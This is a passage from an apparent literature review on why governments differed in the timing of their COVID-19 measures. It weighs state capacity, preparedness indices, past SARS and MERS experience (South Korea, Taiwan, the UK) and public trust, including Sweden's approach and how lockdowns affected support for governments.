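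Ginzburg and colleagues, who measured reaction time from the hundredth case in each of 50 countries, also found that poorer countries acted faster. Within the United States, however, they note that poorer states were less likely to adopt strict measures.

### Preparedness scores and pandemic plans

In Europe, planning for a pandemic does not seem to have made governments react faster, and neither did general competence. Toshkov and colleagues found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index were significantly slower to impose restrictions. Governments that had recently updated their WHO-recommended pandemic plans acted no sooner than those with old plans.

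*The global viralization of policies to contain the spreading of the COVID-19* (Nazif-Muñoz, Peña and colleagues, 2021) used only the rapid-response part of the index, which covers emergency plans, exercises, operations centres, links between health and security authorities, and arrangements for informing the public. Across 172 countries, a score one standard deviation higher on this part was associated with a 36% lower daily chance of closing schools and a 37% higher daily chance of reporting a first case. Better-prepared countries therefore found the virus sooner, though they were slower to close schools.

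These results are not fully independent. The health-system score that Siedschlag and Yan used is another part of the same index, so any mistake in how the index rates countries would affect all three studies.

The contents of the plans may matter more than their existence. Cronert notes that in early 2020 some public health bodies favoured closing schools early, while others, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, recommended milder measures until the virus was spreading within the community. A government that followed an excellent plan of the second type would have closed schools late. Countries score well on the index for having a plan and practising it, so a country that plans to wait can score as well as one that plans to close schools at once.

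### Were capable governments overconfident?

Toshkov and colleagues suggest that governments with high capacity were slow to act in the first weeks because they trusted themselves to deal with the consequences later. They see a similar mistake in Eastern Europe, where governments acted early in the spring and came through the first wave well. They think this success made those governments overconfident, and they were late to impose new restrictions in the autumn, with grave results.

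*The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments' Policy Responses* makes the same argument more formally. A government that knows it will eventually have to lock down gains nothing by waiting, because the outbreak only grows, so its hospital capacity and the cost of closing should not affect when it does so. In the data, however, healthcare capacity and expected economic costs together made up about 65% of what explained the timing of lockdowns, while information about the progress of the pandemic made up about 25%. On this reasoning, strong hospitals and the fear of economic loss distorted governments' view of the risk.

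The argument depends on the lockdown being unavoidable. A government that had a real chance of avoiding one was right to consider how many patients its hospitals could take. Some governments did avoid one in the first wave, so the 65% reflects both misjudgment and sensible calculation.

Overconfidence also implies that capable states were wrong to be confident. State capacity correlated at 0.53 with reported deaths per head up to mid-November 2020, but capable states also have older populations and test more. After Gisselquist and Vaccaro adjusted for age, testing, wealth and population density, capable states no longer had more deaths, and in some models they had fewer. This makes it harder to explain the whole pattern by complacency. However, deaths over most of a year are only a rough guide to decisions taken in March, and a particular government may still have been complacent. None of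 these studies measured how confident ministers were.

### Did weak states know their limits?

The same pattern could also arise because weak governments hurried, rather than because strong ones hesitated. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, said he closed the schools so early because Italy, South Korea and Germany were not prepared for such a pandemic, and El Salvador was much less prepared. Toshkov and colleagues mention that the governments of Ireland and Greece similarly justified their measures by citing the limits of their hospitals.

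Siedschlag and Yan found that countries with weaker health systems tended to act earlier, which supports this account, but the data on hospital beds, the limit that is easiest to count, do not. In Europe, one standard deviation more beds was associated with about 40% fewer cases when schools closed. If governments had acted early because they were short of beds, the countries with fewer beds should have closed first. Bickley and colleagues found a similar pattern for travel, with each additional bed per 1,000 people associated with a roughly 10% higher daily chance of a new restriction.

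Other health resources did not consistently predict how fast countries reacted. In the European data, countries with more nurses and higher health spending closed later, and the number of doctors made no difference. Perhaps ministers acted on a general sense of their country's weakness that bed counts do not capture. That would fit the scores for government effectiveness and for overall health systems, but it is hard to test without evidence of what ministers believed.

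### Did capable states only look slow?

Measuring reaction time from the first confirmed case makes countries that test more look slower, and more capable states tested far more. Gisselquist and Vaccaro report a correlation of 0.79 between state capacity and tests per head by November 2020. Li and Wang cite research suggesting that true infections in Africa may have outnumbered confirmed ones by up to 100 to 1, so a government that closed its schools before its fifth confirmed case may already have had hundreds of infections.

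In the data of Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues, countries reported their first case on average 62 days after 31 December 2019 (standard deviation 18 days) and closed their schools nationally on average 77 days after that date (standard deviation 7 days). Governments therefore differed much more in when they found the virus than in when they closed schools. Many studies treat the time between the first case and school closure as response speed, but it depends mainly on the date of the first case.

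Bickley and colleagues found that, in a simple correlation, more globalised countries took longer to restrict travel after their first case, but timing explained the whole delay. The difference disappeared once the researchers grouped countries by the month of their first case and accounted for the WHO's pandemic declaration. With further controls, the more globalised countries restricted travel sooner.

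Countries with greater state capacity still responded later when studies accounted for differences in detection, though the delay was smaller. Siedschlag and Yan added a score for each country's ability to detect outbreaks early, and weaker health systems were still linked to an earlier response. Toshkov and colleagues controlled for the date of the first case and found a smaller link in the same direction. Cronert counted from the same calendar date for every country and still found the delay. These controls are crude, because a detection score from 2019 is only a rough guide to how many infections a country was finding in February 2020. Early detection probably explains part of the delay, but the published estimates do not show how much.

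### Testing instead of closing

A fourth explanation is that capable governments delayed closures because they could try testing and tracing first. Cronert tested this by repeating the analysis for other measures in about 150 countries. As with school closures, more effective governments were generally later to adopt other disruptive measures, such as closing workplaces. But they were sooner to introduce comprehensive testing and tracing and to protect the elderly.

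Capable governments were early with testing but late with another kind of measure. This is the most useful single result on the question because it counts against two of the other explanations. If early detection only made these governments look slow, it should have done so for every measure timed from the same starting point, including testing. If they had been complacent about the virus in general, they should have been late with testing too.

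A narrower version of the overconfidence explanation is still plausible. A government can start testing early and then rely on it for too long, well after there are more cases than contact tracers can follow. Britain tested early and closed schools late, which fits this explanation but would also fit a reasonable plan that failed.

Cronert's result also does not show whether capable states chose testing or weak states had no choice but to close, because either would produce these figures. For a country like El Salvador, a school closure was one of the few strong measures the government could carry out within a day, while Singapore had others. The statistics compare the two governments with each other, so they cannot show which one departed from what an average government would have done.

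### Why poorer countries gave the opposite result

Among low- and middle-income countries, Nagasivam and colleagues found that greater government effectiveness was associated with a quicker response (odds ratio 13.92). The simplest explanation for the difference from the other studies is that capacity has different effects at different levels. A little more capacity might enable a very weak state to act at all, while in a strong state it provides alternatives to closures.

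That may be true of some measures, but it does not fit school closures well. In Gisselquist and Vaccaro's comparison, the least capable states were the quickest to close schools. Cronert's sample also includes most of the world's poorer countries, and they did not cancel out the delay in the richer ones.

The definition of speed probably matters more. The index Nagasivam and colleagues used combines twelve measures, including testing, contact tracing, face coverings and public information as well as closures and border controls. A government that closed every school and did nothing else would score about 8 of the 25 points it needed and count as slow. One that combined a testing programme with an information campaign, a ban on events and some border controls could easily reach 25. Since effective governments were early with testing and late with closures, an index that adds the two together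 could make either effective or less effective governments look faster, depending on the threshold and the countries. The result held at the other thresholds they tried, but they did not split the index into its parts.

The size of the estimated effect also depends on which other factors the model includes. With no other factors in the model, the odds ratio was 1.44, with an interval from 0.82 to 2.52. A ratio of 1.44 would raise a 50% chance of a quick response to 59%, but the interval is also compatible with no link. With every candidate factor included, the ratio was 8.22, and it reached 13.92 only after the researchers removed the factors that contributed little.

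Political stability probably accounts for much of this jump. Less stable countries responded faster in the adjusted models, and stable countries tend to have more effective governments, so the two effects partly cancel out in the raw figures. The adjusted ratio compares countries that are equally stable but differ in effectiveness. This comparison is legitimate, but it relies on stability actually slowing governments down, and De Simone and Mourao found that politically stable countries restricted internal travel sooner.

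Two analyses that neither paper reports would show whether the studies disagree. One would repeat Cronert's school-closure model for the low- and middle-income countries alone, and the other would run Nagasivam and colleagues' model separately for closures and for health measures. If effectiveness was associated with slower closures and quicker testing in the poorer countries too, the studies would not contradict each other, and the 13.92 would mostly reflect how the index combines the two kinds of response.

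## Experience of earlier outbreaks

Several of the governments that moved first in January 2020 had already dealt with a similar disease. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), caused by a close relative of the COVID-19 virus, broke out in southern China in November 2002, reached 28 other countries and territories and killed 774 people. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, caused a large outbreak in South Korea in 2015. Ru and colleagues found strong signs that governments with this kind of experience were quicker the next time, but Nagasivam and colleagues found the opposite in poorer countries.

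Experience of earlier outbreaks takes three forms. What the public remembers and fears affects how early people pay attention and how readily they obey. Officials who have traced contacts or run a quarantine have practical skills, which can disappear when they retire. Laws and agencies set up after a crisis can outlast everyone who was involved in it. The statistical studies mostly record only whether a country had cases or deaths, so they cannot distinguish between the three.

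### Google searches in January 2020

Ru and colleagues first looked for public memory of earlier outbreaks in Google searches. Google scores each place from 0 to 100 by the share of its searches that use a given word, with the highest-scoring place at 100. The researchers compared these scores for 178 countries and territories outside mainland China from 20 to 31 January 2020, when the news from Wuhan first spread widely. By the end of that period, only 25 of them had any confirmed COVID-19 cases and none had more than 19, so most people were searching for news about a distant outbreak.

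Searches for "SARS" had an average score of 2.6. The 28 places that had SARS cases in 2003 scored about 6 points higher than others with similar wealth, population, COVID-19 cases and trade with China, and the ten that had SARS deaths scored about 14 points higher. Searches for "coronavirus" had an average score of 9.2, and places with SARS deaths scored about 19 points higher than others on the same continent. Seventeen years after the SARS epidemic, people in the places it had hit were still quicker to look up a similar new disease.

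Leaving out Asia, which was closer to the outbreak, hardly changed the gap in searches for "SARS" between places with and without SARS deaths. This check is fairly weak, though, because only Canada, France and South Africa had SARS deaths outside Asia, and France and South Africa had one each.

### How governments reacted to rising cases

For government action, Ru and colleagues used a Cox model on 142 countries, again without mainland China, from January to 10 May 2020. They timed six measures from the Oxford tracker and counted each only at its strictest level, so a school closure had to cover all schools. The clock started at a country's first confirmed case. In simplified form, the model is

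h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁C + b₂CS + b₃S + …)

C is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of confirmed cases so far, and S is 1 for countries with SARS deaths and 0 for others. The remaining terms cover wealth, population, trade with China and continent. b₁ measures how strongly the daily chance of acting rises with cases in countries without SARS deaths, and b₁ + b₂ measures the same for countries with SARS deaths.

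For school closures, b₁ is 0.602 and b₂ is 0.738. Each doubling of cases therefore multiplied the daily chance of closure by about 1.5 (2^0.602) in countries without SARS deaths and by about 2.5 (2^(0.602 + 0.738)) in countries with them. The table gives the same calculation for all six measures, beside the percentages that Ru and colleagues published.

| Strictest form of the measure | Effect of doubling cases, no SARS deaths | Effect of doubling cases, SARS deaths | Published difference |
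|---|---|---|---|
| School closure | × 1.5 | × 2.5 | 115% |
| Workplace closure | × 1.3 | × 2.5 | 195% |
| Cancelling public events | × 1.7 | × 2.1 | 65% |
| Limits on gatherings | × 1.1 | × 1.4 | 119% |
| Limits on internal movement | × 1.3 | × 2.0 | 126% |
| International travel controls | × 1.2 | × 1.7 | 143% |

Ru and colleagues used a calculation that makes little sense to get their best-known result, that the link between cases and containment measures was 65 to 195% stronger in countries with SARS deaths. For schools, they divided the hazard ratio for the SARS term (2.09) by the hazard ratio for cases (1.83) and reported the result, 1.145, as "114.51% higher". If SARS had made no difference, the SARS term's hazard ratio would have been 1, and the same method would still have given a 55% stronger link. This doesn't affect the underlying coefficients, and all six differences are statistically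 significant.

A stronger reaction to rising cases is also not necessarily a faster response. The term b₃ shifts the chance of acting in countries that had SARS deaths, whatever the number of cases, and the results table omits its value. If b₃ is strongly negative, these countries' governments may have been less likely than others to act at ten cases but more likely at a thousand. Singapore, which had SARS deaths, kept its schools open until it had 1,481 confirmed cases.

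When Ru and colleagues counted any SARS case as experience, rather than only deaths, the link was generally weaker and significant for only four of the six measures. They take this as a sign that deaths have a stronger effect. Their results were consistent when they excluded Asian countries.

The figures above come from the June 2020 working paper by Ru and colleagues. The version they published in *Management Science* in 2021 has the same conclusions. It also reports that early attention to the virus was associated with larger stock market falls in SARS countries, and that people there complied better with distancing rules. Better compliance could be one way public memory speeds up a government, since a minister who expects people to obey has less reason to wait.

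### Poorer countries again

Of the 116 low- and middle-income countries that Nagasivam and colleagues studied, 17 had recorded at least one case of SARS or MERS. Their odds of a quick response were 0.19 times those of the other countries (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.87). That would lower a 50% chance of a quick response to 16%, with a confidence interval of 4% to 47%.

The finding is fragile. It had the same direction in all nine combinations of threshold and time limit tested, but was significant in only six. It was also not significant when the model included all the other candidate factors, or none of them. Of the 17 governments with experience, 5 reacted quickly, compared with 52 of the other 99, which gives an unadjusted odds ratio of 0.38. If three more of the 17 had reached the threshold in time, the two groups would have been almost level, at 47% and 53%.

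The coding of experience explains some of the conflict with Ru and colleagues. It treats a country with one imported case the same as Vietnam, which had 63 SARS infections and 5 deaths by June 2003, according to *The Unknown Known*. Nagasivam and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that Vietnam reacted rapidly in 2020 while Indonesia and Thailand were slower. The sample also leaves out mainland China and, because they are rich, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea, so it lacks most of the places outside the Middle East that SARS and MERS hit hardest.

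Still, a crude measure of experience would normally weaken the link rather than reverse it. The starting point may explain the reversal better. Many of the countries SARS reached were close to China and found COVID-19 early. To count as quick, they, like Nepal, had to act before most of the world was alarmed. The model controls for whether a country's first case came before 11 March, but it treats a first case in mid-January like one on 10 March. A negative link could therefore appear even if experience made no difference.

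Nagasivam and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that people in some of these countries wore masks and took other precautions voluntarily, so governments had less need for sweeping measures. If so, both findings could be correct, because Nagasivam and colleagues measured only the first week, and Ru and colleagues measured how governments reacted as cases grew. An experienced government might trace the first imported cases without closing anything, then impose strict measures once cases rose.

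Comparisons within Asia suggest that governments with experience of earlier outbreaks reacted faster to COVID-19. *Effective COVID-19 Control* scored how promptly Asian governments took their first measures and found that Hong Kong, Taiwan, Vietnam and Singapore, all of which had SARS deaths, were by far the fastest. *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19* gives the United States as a counterexample, since it had seen both SARS and MERS but did badly in the first months of COVID-19.

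### South Korea after MERS

South Korea shows how poorly a yes-or-no code can capture experience. It had a few SARS cases in 2003 but no deaths, so Ru and colleagues' main analysis treats it as a country without experience. Its formative outbreak was MERS in 2015, when one infected traveller set off a chain of infections, mostly in hospitals, with 186 cases and 38 deaths. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* calls that outbreak a "painful memory" that people still had in 2020.

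The government had handled MERS badly. *Infectious disease-related laws*, written before COVID-19, reports that MERS was not on the statutory list of infectious diseases when the first patients tested positive, and that national auditors found investigators had started late and stopped too soon. The health ministry published its own review in 2016. According to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, the review found that tracing, isolation and quarantine had ended the outbreak without any new drug or vaccine, and its main lesson was that a late diagnosis could turn one patient into a super-spreader.

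Parliament then rewrote the infectious disease law. Shin and Ki (2026), in *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*, separate the changes that followed MERS from those made during COVID-19:

| Area | After MERS | During COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease investigators | 30 at the health ministry, 2 in each of 16 local governments | 100 at the ministry, and posts in local districts |
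| Patients' movements | Duty to publish routes, transport and clinics visited | Limits on what officials publish, and a right of appeal |
| People who refuse isolation | Police or officials may escort them to testing and isolation | Compulsory testing of suspected cases and heavier penalties |
| Support | Paid leave in quarantine, compensation for hospitals | Part of the hospitals' compensation in advance, compensation for small businesses |
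| National agency | Emergency operations centre | Independent disease control agency |

Shin and Ki's division is useful, though they are not neutral judges of these laws because they worked with experts who had helped make them. By January 2020 South Korea had legal powers to find, isolate and publicise cases. It had used its new surveillance system to contain an imported MERS case in 2018, according to *The Korean 3T Practice*. The independent agency, which observers often credit to MERS, was not established until September 2020.

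South Korea's first COVID-19 case appeared on 20 January. Biotech firms soon had test kits, and the country became able to test more than 20,000 people a day, which *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* attributes to the MERS outbreak. On 26 February, 37 days after the first case, the National Assembly passed amendments to three health laws. *Effective Control of COVID-19 in South Korea* argues that experience of MERS made these changes quick, but the country was by then in its first large COVID-19 outbreak, which is also a strong reason for a parliament to act quickly.

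These powers gave South Korea the same alternative to closures that Cronert found among capable governments, so a study that measured only how quickly governments ordered closures would miss most of the powers' benefit.

### Taiwan after SARS

Taiwan counted 668 likely SARS infections in 2003, but its legal framework is older. *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster* dates both the Communicable Disease Control Act and the merger that created Taiwan's disease control agency to 1999. Taiwan added to this system after SARS. All its airports have had infrared scanners to detect feverish passengers since 2004, according to *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation*.

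Taiwanese officials began using these arrangements on 31 December 2019, the day the WHO learned of the cluster in Wuhan, when they started health checks on flights from the city. From 5 January they tested recent visitors to Wuhan who had a fever or respiratory symptoms for 26 viruses, including SARS and MERS (*Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies* gives both dates). On 15 January the disease control agency put the new disease in the same legal category as MERS and Ebola. On 20 January it activated a central command centre to coordinate all ministries. Taiwan's first case was confirmed the next day (*How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19*).

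On 27 January, Taiwan began using patients' health insurance cards to alert doctors to their travel history, and on 6 February it began rationing masks (*Lessons learned from Taiwan's response to the COVID-19 pandemic*). On 7 February it barred foreigners who had been in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao in the previous two weeks. Lin, Wu and Wu (2020) explain in *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis* that the act gave ministers a legal basis for central command. When they wrote in early spring, Taiwan had 267 confirmed infections and two deaths.

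Little of this counts as a fast response by most measures in the statistical literature. Checks on arriving flights score low on the Oxford tracker. A ban on travellers from some places gets less than the tracker's top score for travel, and Ru and colleagues counted only the top score. Measures that start timing at the first case also leave out the three weeks of work before it.

It is hard to say how much of Taiwan's speed came from SARS, because Taiwan also had other reasons to watch Wuhan for itself, including its closeness to China and its exclusion from the WHO. But its scanners and border quarantine can be traced to 2003, and *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* describes officials updating SARS-era practices.

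### The United Kingdom and influenza

The United Kingdom also had experience of outbreaks, but it planned for a different kind from COVID-19. According to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the country had one confirmed SARS infection and no deaths. Even so, a government agency correctly concluded in 2005 that tracing, quarantine and isolation at home could control such an outbreak without a rapid test or a vaccine, and that the country lacked the staff to do this at scale. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was mild, and Hallett thinks it lulled ministers into a "false sense of security".

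Britain's health department wrote its only pandemic strategy in 2011, for influenza. The planners assumed that half the population might fall ill and that 2.5% of the sick might die, which would mean up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. They also assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading in the country, so they aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks while encouraging healthy people to carry on as normal for as long as possible. The strategy did not cover suppression, which means driving infections down until the epidemic shrinks. Ministers who followed it would have closed schools late, if at all.

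Officials had chances to notice the gap. In February 2016 they held Exercise Alice, a simulated MERS outbreak, and asked how South Korea had managed its real outbreak. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. Nobody took responsibility for these actions, and the department did not complete the paper or the comparison. In September 2020 it conceded that a fuller understanding of Asian responses might have helped it start building testing systems earlier. A much larger exercise in October 2016, Cygnus, began in the seventh week of an imaginary influenza pandemic, too late to practise stopping one.

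Britain did know how to handle small outbreaks. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, it set up specialist centres for dangerous airborne infections, with eight beds in total. Hallett found that officials planned for these infections separately from pandemics, so nobody asked how to trace and isolate thousands of people. This helps explain why Britain adopted testing and tracing early in 2020 but could not keep it up as cases multiplied.

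Planning for influenza may not have been the real mistake. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told the Inquiry that the doctrine did more damage than the choice of virus, because the plan was "a strategy for dealing with the disastrous effect of a pandemic" and not for preventing one. Hancock had an interest in blaming a document that his predecessors had approved, but his argument is a good one. An influenza plan that covered border checks, mass tracing and closures would have helped somewhat against a coronavirus, while a coronavirus plan that assumed the virus could not be stopped would have led to the same delay.

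However, the plan does not explain why Britain acted later than its neighbours. George Osborne, finance minister from 2010 to 2016, said that, as far as he knew, no Western finance ministry had planned for people to stay at home for months. Governments without such plans still locked down before Britain did, and the 2011 strategy did not bind ministers, who abandoned it within weeks.

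## Public trust

Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy expected healthy people to carry on as normal. In March 2020, governments that wanted people to stay at home could advise it or order it, and advice works only if people follow it. Some researchers therefore think governments with trusting citizens could hold off on orders. Others have asked whether countries with trusting citizens had fewer infections and deaths.

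Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues (2023), in *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic*, define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to a person or institution, expecting them to act well without being watched. Trust in government is trust in the people and institutions that run a country. Interpersonal trust, also called social trust, is trust in other members of society. Surveys usually measure it by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with them.

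Whether trust made governments act sooner is a separate question from whether it made their measures work better. A government can be slow to close schools in a country where nearly everyone follows its advice. Devine, Gaskell and colleagues (2021), in *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, reviewed 12 early papers and found only one on the timing of measures, an early version of Toshkov and colleagues' study. Researchers sometimes confuse the two questions. Devine and colleagues (2023) cite the same study as evidence that trust slows governments and so leads to more deaths, but the study measured only when governments acted.

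### Later closures where trust was higher

European governments acted later where people trusted them more, and trust between people was linked to an even longer delay. Toshkov and colleagues found that countries with one standard deviation more interpersonal trust had about 3.4 times as many confirmed cases when they closed schools, a delay of a little over five days if cases double every three days. Interpersonal trust was more strongly linked to delay than government effectiveness was.

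This estimate controls only for population. Adding the date of the first case and a score for political freedom reduced the figure for interpersonal trust to about 2.2 times as many cases, or a little over three days. Political freedom was linked in the same direction (about 1.3 times as many cases), but the link was no longer statistically significant.

Europe's freest countries also tend to be its most trusting, so the regression has too few countries that differ on only one of the two to show that trust matters and freedom does not. The standard errors imply that a country one standard deviation higher in trust could plausibly have closed its schools at anywhere from 1.3 to 3.7 times as many cases, and a country one standard deviation higher in freedom at 0.8 to 2.2 times as many. The combined estimate is more reliable, and implies that a country one standard deviation higher on both would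 have closed its schools at about 2.8 times as many cases.

Freedom could well slow a government's response by itself. Toshkov and colleagues point out that governments in free societies have to justify restrictions more thoroughly and don't usually use heavy-handed measures. Competent administration is another rival explanation, since well-run European countries also tend to have high public trust. None of the researchers' four multi-factor models includes both trust and government effectiveness.

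Trust may also affect case counts. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found more complete infection data in countries where people trusted health workers, perhaps because people there were more willing to get tested. If so, better testing may explain part of the apparent delay in these countries, as it may for well-run governments.

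Few other studies address this question. *Cooperation and Trust Across Societies During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found no consistent link between trust among strangers and how strict a country's policies were. This does not contradict the European result, which concerned speed rather than strictness, but it is a reason not to generalise from those 31 countries.

### Advice instead of orders

The usual explanation is that trusted governments can rely on advice and therefore delay orders. This explanation depends on several claims, some of which have much better support than others.

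In a meta-analysis of 67 studies with nearly 1.5 million observations, Devine and colleagues found that people who trust their government are more likely to follow its advice, but the correlation is only small to moderate. Compliance was more closely related to trust in government than to trust in health authorities. Many of the studies rely on people's reports of their own behaviour, which are a weak measure. In one Danish survey, for example, 30% of respondents said they had isolated themselves for the entire epidemic.

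Trust helps only if the advice is good. In the United States, people who trusted President Trump complied less with public health measures and were less willing to be vaccinated. Even a government that expects its citizens to listen has to tell them early what to do.

Ministers must then expect people to comply, and plan on it. This is the hardest claim to check, because none of these studies surveyed ministers about their expectations. Advice must also slow the virus enough to make orders unnecessary, or ministers must at least believe it will. Advice was not enough in England, where cases kept growing by about 6% a day under voluntary distancing. But people in England are less trusting than people in Nordic countries, and more people might comply elsewhere.

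Finally, the argument assumes that governments prefer advice because orders are burdensome. Orders clearly are burdensome, but trust reduces that burden too, because a trusted government can expect people to obey without much policing. Toshkov and colleagues acknowledge that trust can work in both directions, and older theories of trust mostly predicted that it would make strict measures easier to adopt. The argument therefore explains why a trusted government could wait, but doesn't show that it would.

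Trusting citizens may also worry less and so put less pressure on ministers. A ten-country survey described in Devine and colleagues' 2021 review found that people who trusted their government thought the virus less risky. However, the later meta-analysis found no consistent link between trust and perceived risk, with some results positive and others negative.

### Sweden and its neighbours

Sweden is the clearest example of a government that relied on trust, because its leaders said they did. The prime minister, Stefan Löfven, called on Swedes to face the crisis with "everyone taking responsibility for themselves, for each other and for our country" (quoted in Casey, 2023, *Covid-19*). The authorities recommended working from home, keeping a distance and washing hands, and kept primary schools open.

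In October 2021, a commission appointed by the government found that Sweden's measures in spring 2020 had come late, both compared with its Nordic neighbours and given how far the virus had spread (Cyprus Mail, *Sweden acted too slowly as pandemic swept country, commission finds*, 2021). Its final report, in February 2022, concluded that Sweden had been right not to lock down but should have introduced more measures earlier (Medical Xpress, *Sweden right not to lockdown for COVID*, 2022). The commission wrote that more intrusive measures at the outset "would have bought time and enabled other steps to be considered" (quoted by BNN Bloomberg, 2022).

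The commission thus accepted that a government could rely on advice, but thought that this one had acted too late. The public's willingness to follow advice helps only once the government has given it.

Sweden's death toll looks good or bad depending on the comparison. The Local's *Insufficient and late* (2021) notes that the toll far exceeded those of the other Nordic countries. The commission's own summary, *Sweden in the pandemic*, calls Sweden average for Europe in deaths during the first two waves. Over 2020 and 2021 together, Sweden had some of the lowest excess mortality in Europe, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years. The Nordic comparison is the most useful for judging the decisions of March 2020, because those countries are the most like Sweden and the two-year figure also reflects vaccination and much later decisions.

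The biggest problem for the argument about trust is that it cannot explain why Sweden acted later than neighbours that are about as trusting. Denmark is a high-trust country too, yet its score on the Oxford tracker in mid-March 2020 was three times Sweden's. Denmark locked down on 18 March, five days before the United Kingdom, according to *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020). Finland also scored far above Sweden in mid-March, and *Does social trust slow down or speed up the transmission of COVID-19?* (Min, 2020) lists it among the countries with the highest social trust.

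The contrast between Denmark and Sweden does not refute the European pattern, which mostly reflects differences between trusting countries in the north and west and less trusting ones in the east. Denmark may have reacted early compared with Sweden but late, by its case count, compared with Slovakia or Bulgaria. The Nordic countries show that a trusted government can use its position to give orders early, as Denmark's did, or to avoid giving them, as Sweden's did. Other features of Sweden may have contributed, such as a crisis management system designed to keep public bodies working as close to normal as possible.

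### Infections and deaths

There is more evidence on whether trust improved outcomes than on whether it sped up government reaction, and it is more favourable to trust. The best-known study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* by Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2022), covers 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It uses estimates of all infections, derived from deaths, hospital admissions, reported cases and antibody surveys, so its findings depend less on how much each country tested. It adjusts the infection rates for season, altitude, wealth, population density and likely earlier exposure to similar viruses, then compares them with 28 factors, one at a time.

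Because they tested so many factors, Bollyky and colleagues set a stricter significance level of 0.0018 (0.05 divided by 28). Trust in government, trust between people and low corruption met it, while preparedness scores, hospital capacity and government effectiveness did not.

If the links were causal and every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections (range 5.7 to 17.8%). The same calculation for trust between people gives 40.3% fewer (24.3 to 51.4%). The two figures come from separate calculations and can't be added.

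Neither kind of trust was linked to the share of infected people who died. That makes sense if trust works mainly by changing behaviour, which affects who catches the virus more than who survives it. But the study does not show how trust changed behaviour early on. Countries with more trust vaccinated more people, but trust was already linked to infections by October 2020, before vaccines were available. How far people reduced their movements, measured with smartphone data, was significantly linked only to low corruption.

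The main weakness, as in the studies of speed, is that comparing one factor at a time cannot show which of several related factors matters. Countries where people distrust each other also tend to have high inequality and corrupt governments. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, reanalysed the infection rates from the *Lancet* study and found that they were lower where people trusted each other, governments were less corrupt and incomes were more equal, but had no significant correlation with trust in government.

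Casey got nearly the opposite result for deaths. Across 35 mostly rich countries up to mid-November 2020, countries with ten percentage points more trust in government tended to have about 75 fewer deaths per million people. Trust between people had a weaker link to deaths that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both mattered less over the following year, so pre-pandemic trust seems to have helped most at the start.

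Later studies mostly agree that trusting countries did better, although they put very different numbers on it:

- *The importance of generalized trust for mortality and economic activity* (2025) covers 42 European countries up to April 2021. One standard deviation more trust in others went with a 43% lower COVID-19 death rate.
- Rountree, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Association of COVID-19 outcomes with measures of institutional and interpersonal trust*, compared 61 countries. Those with low trust had about 1,200 more COVID-19 deaths per million people than those with high trust, with a range of about 500 to 1,900.

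Close ties between people can also spread a virus. A study of 84 countries found fewer deaths where people trusted public institutions and more where they trusted and belonged to groups (McGill Newsroom's *Study of 84 countries links social trust and belonging to COVID-19 mortality*). Min found that infections in high-trust countries reached their first peak sooner. An early peak can mean that the virus spread quickly or that people brought it under control quickly, and Min thinks both happened. People who trust each other may keep meeting for longer, then change their behaviour together once they see the danger.

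The link between trust and lower excess mortality can reverse over time, even within one country. German states with more trust in institutions had lower excess mortality in the first year, but their excess mortality rose more in the second and third years (*Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic*). This is weak evidence that trust did harm, because Germany has only 16 states and a state that avoided deaths early has more vulnerable people who could die later.

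Countries with high public trust could therefore have closed schools later and still have had fewer infections. People there may have kept their distance before governments ordered them to, or complied for longer afterwards. Most of these studies also run well into 2021, so a delay of three to five days in March 2020 is a small part of what they measure.

### Support for governments in lockdown

Trust also changed in response to what governments did. Bol and colleagues happened to be running an online survey in 15 Western European countries between 2 March and 3 April 2020, and seven of those countries locked down during it. Because the day people answered was unrelated to politics, the researchers could compare those who answered just before a lockdown with similar people who answered just after.

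Support for the party of the prime minister or president was about 4 percentage points higher after the lockdown began. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy were each about 3% higher on the scales used. School and workplace closures had no such effect, and announcing a lockdown had no significant effect. The researchers date Italy's lockdown to 13 March, four days after the nationwide order, but their results hardly changed when they left out any one country.

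One study concludes that citizens understood why lockdowns were necessary and rewarded the governments responsible. Schraff disputes this in *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic*, which uses a Dutch household survey from March 2020. Trust was already rising before the lockdown, and Schraff attributes this to fear as cases multiplied, which made people rally around existing institutions.

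The disagreement matters for speed because a government has a political reason to act if voters reward lockdowns, but if they rally around whoever is in office when cases rise, a government that hesitates also gains support, at least for a while. Bol and colleagues controlled for the number of deaths and for time, and found neither had a significant effect. But lockdowns and rising cases came so close together that a month-long survey can barely separate their effects.

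The duration of this support varied. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* found that support for New Zealand's governing Labour party rose at once and stayed higher for the five months studied, although voters of the main opposition party soon returned to their earlier views. In Germany, trust in political institutions rose sharply in the first year and then fell considerably, according to the University of Oldenburg's *How the COVID-19 pandemic has affected political trust*. Trust in the police and in newspapers did not return to its earlier level until spring 2023.

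## Experts' access to decisions

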